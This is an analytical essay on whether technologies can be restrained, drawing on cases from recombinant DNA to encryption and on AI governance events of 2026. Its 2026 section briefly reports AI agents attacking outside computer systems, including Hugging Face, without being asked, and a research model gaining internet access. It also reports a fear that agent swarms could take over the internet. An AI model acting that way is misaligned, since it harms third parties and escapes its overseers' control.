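Biologists managed the quickest and most orderly restraint. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to pause certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. The group feared that an altered bacterium might escape and spread disease. Scientists largely complied until February 1975, when about 140 people met at Asilomar in California. They agreed on safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments and continued to ban the most dangerous ones. The American government issued guidelines the next year and gradually relaxed them when the feared accidents did not happen. By 1982 patients could buy human insulin made by altered bacteria.

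Biologists paused certain genetic engineering experiments for about seven months, then did most of them more carefully. The moratorium is a good precedent for a pause, but nobody involved was trying to prevent genetic engineering permanently. It also worked in a small field that depended on public grants, which governments could withhold from anyone who broke the rules.

Restraint on human cloning has lasted much longer. Dolly the sheep, born in 1996, was the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Thirty years later, there is no confirmed case of a cloned human. Many countries ban the practice, though no binding treaty covers the whole world. Grace finds this notable because governments held back without any explicit agreement, even though she thinks cloning could have made their countries more competitive.

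People had strong reasons besides ethics not to try cloning humans. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and few parents would accept such odds. Any advantage to a country would also come slowly. If a government cloned its best physicist today, the clone might become a good physicist in 25 years, but might also choose another career.

Such restraint can break down. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls when they were embryos. A Chinese court sent him to prison, and other scientists didn't rush to copy him, so the norm survived. But AI Impacts points out that people can tolerate an occasional failure with most technologies, because the harm depends on how much of the technology there is. If a single AI system could endanger the world, a rule that stopped all but one developer would not be enough.

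Nuclear power is a case of partial restraint. Italians voted against it in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, and Italy closed its last plants in 1990. Germany decided to phase out its reactors after the Fukushima accident of 2011 and shut the last three in 2023. The United States never banned nuclear power, but AI Impacts estimates that safety oversight has made plants there ten times as expensive to build.

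*On Inevitability* goes too far in calling nuclear power "effectively illegal everywhere". France gets about two thirds of its electricity from it, and China is building many reactors. Italy imports some of France's nuclear electricity. Countries made different choices about the same technology, which is evidence against a strong form of determinism, but no country's decision prevented the others from using it.

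AI Impacts also draws attention to a less obvious effect. A technology usually gets cheaper by a fixed fraction each time the total amount built doubles. Suppose that fraction is 20 per cent. After two doublings, a plant costs

0.8² = 64 per cent of the original price

and after five doublings

0.8⁵ ≈ 33 per cent

So restrictions that stop a country at two doublings leave it with plants that cost almost twice as much as they could have, and the high price discourages anyone from building more. Restraint can therefore become easier to keep up over time. It isn't clear that this would happen with AI. A company forbidden to release a model loses revenue and learns less from customers, but it can still use the model internally to help develop the next one.

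Sweden and Switzerland gave up a more tempting technology, the atomic bomb. Sweden began secret research related to the bomb in 1945, and in the 1950s its military commander argued publicly for having one. The governing Social Democrats were divided, so in 1958 they postponed the decision while allowing research officially for defence against nuclear attack. Over the following years the public turned against the idea, and many officers came to prefer spending the money on aircraft and other conventional weapons. Swedish leaders also had some reason to expect American help in a war. In 1968 Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which most countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons.

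The public didn't force Switzerland to abandon its nuclear weapons programme. The government declared in 1958 that the army should have nuclear weapons, and in 1962 voters rejected a constitutional ban on them. But the programme never got far. It would have been expensive, Switzerland had little uranium, and a 1964 scandal over the cost of fighter jets weakened the military's standing. Switzerland signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and ratified it in 1977, but didn't dissolve the last committee studying nuclear weapons until 1988.

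These two countries could probably have built bombs and have now gone without them for more than half a century. They were not unusual, since Maas reports that governments abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they pursued or considered. This is impressive if the aim is to keep the number of nuclear states small, but much less so if the aim is to prevent the first bomb, which the United States had built by 1945.

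The inevitability claim about AGI concerns the first system that anyone builds. Suppose 35 independent programmes each have a 75 per cent chance of ending in restraint. The chance that all of them do is

0.75³⁵ ≈ 0.00004

or about one in 24,000. With only three programmes it would be 42 per cent. Real programmes aren't independent, since a treaty or a frightening accident can stop several at once, and a rival's success can revive one that had stalled. Still, the example shows why it matters so much that very few companies can afford to build frontier AI, and why a record of most countries holding back is little comfort once many can.

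Attempts to restrict strong encryption, which scrambles messages so well that even governments struggle to read them, failed. The United States had long treated it as a munition and restricted its export. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free encryption program, and copies soon appeared abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years but never charged him. In 1993 the government proposed the Clipper Chip, a device for encrypting telephone calls, with officials holding copies of the keys, but hardly anyone wanted to buy one.

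Barnett and colleagues say these efforts collapsed within five years. That is about right for the Clipper Chip, but the export controls began much earlier, and the government didn't lift most of them until 2000. The controls probably slowed the spread of good encryption in ordinary products, but they couldn't stop it, because copying a program costs almost nothing. Zimmermann's supporters published PGP's source code as a book, which they could legally export, so that people abroad could scan it back into a computer.

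AI resembles both encryption and nuclear power. A finished model is a file, and once its developer publishes it, recalling it is about as hopeless as recalling PGP. Training a frontier model takes enormous data centres, which are as hard to hide as reactors. But AI Impacts notes that an inspector could recognise a reactor early in its construction, whereas a data centre training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine. Governments would therefore have to control what happens inside the data centres before anyone publishes the model.

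### Mechanize's rule

Barnett and colleagues at Mechanize accept that people have restrained some technologies but argue that restraint fails when a technology offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages" and has no good substitute. People could limit nuclear power because they had coal, gas and hydroelectric dams. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, so several countries built them despite international efforts to stop them. Besides encryption, their examples of failed restraint include Catholic monarchies' attempts to control the printing press and Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery, which smugglers defeated by taking the designs abroad.

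The five cases fit the rule fairly well:

| Case | Quick, large advantage? | Good substitute? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Yes, within about a decade | Only for some uses | A pause of months, then regulation |
| Human cloning | No | Yes, for most parents | No confirmed case in 30 years |
| Nuclear power | Moderate | Yes | Some countries gave it up |
| Swedish and Swiss bombs | Yes, in their generals' view | Perhaps American protection | Both countries gave them up |
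| Strong encryption | Yes, for banks and online shops | No | The controls failed |

Sweden and Switzerland are the hardest cases for Mechanize to explain. Barnett and colleagues could say that American protection gave these countries a substitute for their own bomb, and leaders at the time did take that protection into account. But America could offer it only because it had nuclear weapons. A country might similarly do without superintelligence because an ally had it, but the world would still have superintelligence.

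Drago calls the rule unfalsifiable and also points out that renewable energy once cost too much to replace fossil fuels. Governments and investors worried about climate change paid for it anyway, and the price fell as companies built more solar panels and wind turbines, until renewables could compete. Drago puts their share of the world's electricity at close to half, but they produce about a third. The higher figure is nearer to their share of generating capacity.

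On Barnett and colleagues' own account, people can restrain a technology if it has a good substitute, and Drago's example shows that people can create substitutes on purpose. The rule therefore leaves more room for choice than they suggest, even though they could rightly reply that subsidising a technology is easier than giving one up and that the world still burns huge amounts of coal.

For AI, Drago proposes systems that are superhuman only in narrow fields, and tools that make workers more productive without replacing them. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is his model for the first kind. Such systems might provide many of the medical benefits that people hope to get from AGI. They seem less likely to satisfy a general who thinks that superintelligence would win wars, or an investor who hopes to automate every job. Drago says there is no guarantee that his approach will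 work.

One could still test the rule on past technologies. Researchers would collect forecasts that engineers, generals and investors made before anyone knew whether a technology would go ahead. People who didn't know the outcome would then score how large and quick each technology's advantages seemed, and note whether it had a substitute. If Mechanize is right, somebody should have built every feasible technology that scored high and had no substitute, so the rule would be wrong if several of these went unbuilt for decades. Choosing the cases would be difficult, since neither side's present list is a fair sample. Maas and Grace look for cases of restraint, and Barnett and colleagues mostly pick cases where restraint failed.

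The rule also needs a deadline. Barnett and colleagues say that cloning is weak evidence because only one generation has passed since it became possible, but they could say the same after two generations or ten. With a deadline of 30 years, the rule would fail if governments knew how to build superintelligence and still expected it to bring a decisive advantage, but kept it from being built for that long. If all the capable states agreed to hold back, with serious inspections, and one of them soon built it anyway, that would support the rule and count against Drago's view.

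### AI in 2026

Several attempts to restrain AI in 2026 give an early indication of whether it can be slowed. According to an October article in Lawfare, the US Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic, a leading AI company, withdraw its two most advanced models, but they returned only 19 days later, on 1 July.

By then some developers were asking for restraint too. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that Anthropic called in early June for developers to slow or suspend their work, and that in late July Altman said developers might have to slow down voluntarily. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed a petition asking the US government to help pace the automation of AI research. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, quit the industry and accused both companies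 of "gambling with our lives".

Amodei published his own call, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), a few days later, on 12 September. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems without being asked to, including those of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

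He proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so that the evaluators could check whether the companies kept their promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree, with government help, on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step only.

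Amodei said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He hoped to gain a year or two to make AI safer before it reached critical levels of ability. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. That is a reasonable argument about technical research, but governments could also have used a pause to negotiate and set up inspections, which didn't require better models.

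Murphy (2026), in *Altman, Musk Back Anthropic's Call to Slow AI Development*, counted three chief executives in favour of a slowdown by the end of that day. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, was more suspicious, because Anthropic was winning the race when it asked everyone to slow down. Amodei's essay gives this suspicion some support, since it promises that coordinated pacing would preserve developers' commercial advantage and America's lead. But the leading company can also have good reasons to want a slowdown, and Altman and Musk backed the call although their companies were behind. Karpf argues more convincingly that companies shouldn't decide how fast they go.

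President Trump was unenthusiastic, telling reporters the next day that "very negative forces" were raising fears about things that wouldn't happen and that "whoever wins AI wins", though he conceded that there could be guardrails. On 29 September he and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document that Trump called "morally binding". The accord calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and refers only vaguely to possible future laws.

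Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary, and Basu says its message to the companies is to press ahead and police themselves. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start". It adopted something like the first of his three steps but set no limit on the speed of progress.

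OpenAI did stop some work that month. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, says the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October that had fallen short in safety tests. Yet on 29 September, during the pause, OpenAI launched new products, including a more independent personal assistant. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic also released new frontier models.

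An 11-day pause delays AGI by at most 11 days, and by less if the company later makes up the time. OpenAI would need about 33 such pauses to delay AGI by even one of the years Amodei wants. A lasting limit on speed would delay it far more. If companies took two years to do what they would otherwise do in one, that alone would add a year. No such limit was in force by the end of November.

China's part is harder to judge. In September the White House set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Catherine Thorbecke wrote in December, in *The AI arms race has a new front*, that Trump said he and President Xi had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" when they met in Shenzhen in November, but gave no details. In its own account, China said AI should stay "always under human control". A hotline could help build trust and might reduce the danger that an accident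 starts a conflict, but neither government promised to slow down.

Amodei returned to the subject that month in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and he outlined a law that would require them, along with risk assessments and testing. The law would also set speed limits to prevent AI from taking over its own development completely. But he still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely.

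OpenAI's pause doesn't refute him, since he means stopping all AI development, not one company's work for 11 days. The events of 2026 also fit the view of Barnett and colleagues, who expect people to delay and regulate AI but never give it up. But nobody has yet tried the kind of agreement that would test their rule. People's choices in 2026 affected when companies trained their models and which ones they released. It is still unknown whether people can do more than that, because in these cases, old and new, the whole world has never lastingly gone without a technology that it knew how to build and that promised its builders as much as AGI does.
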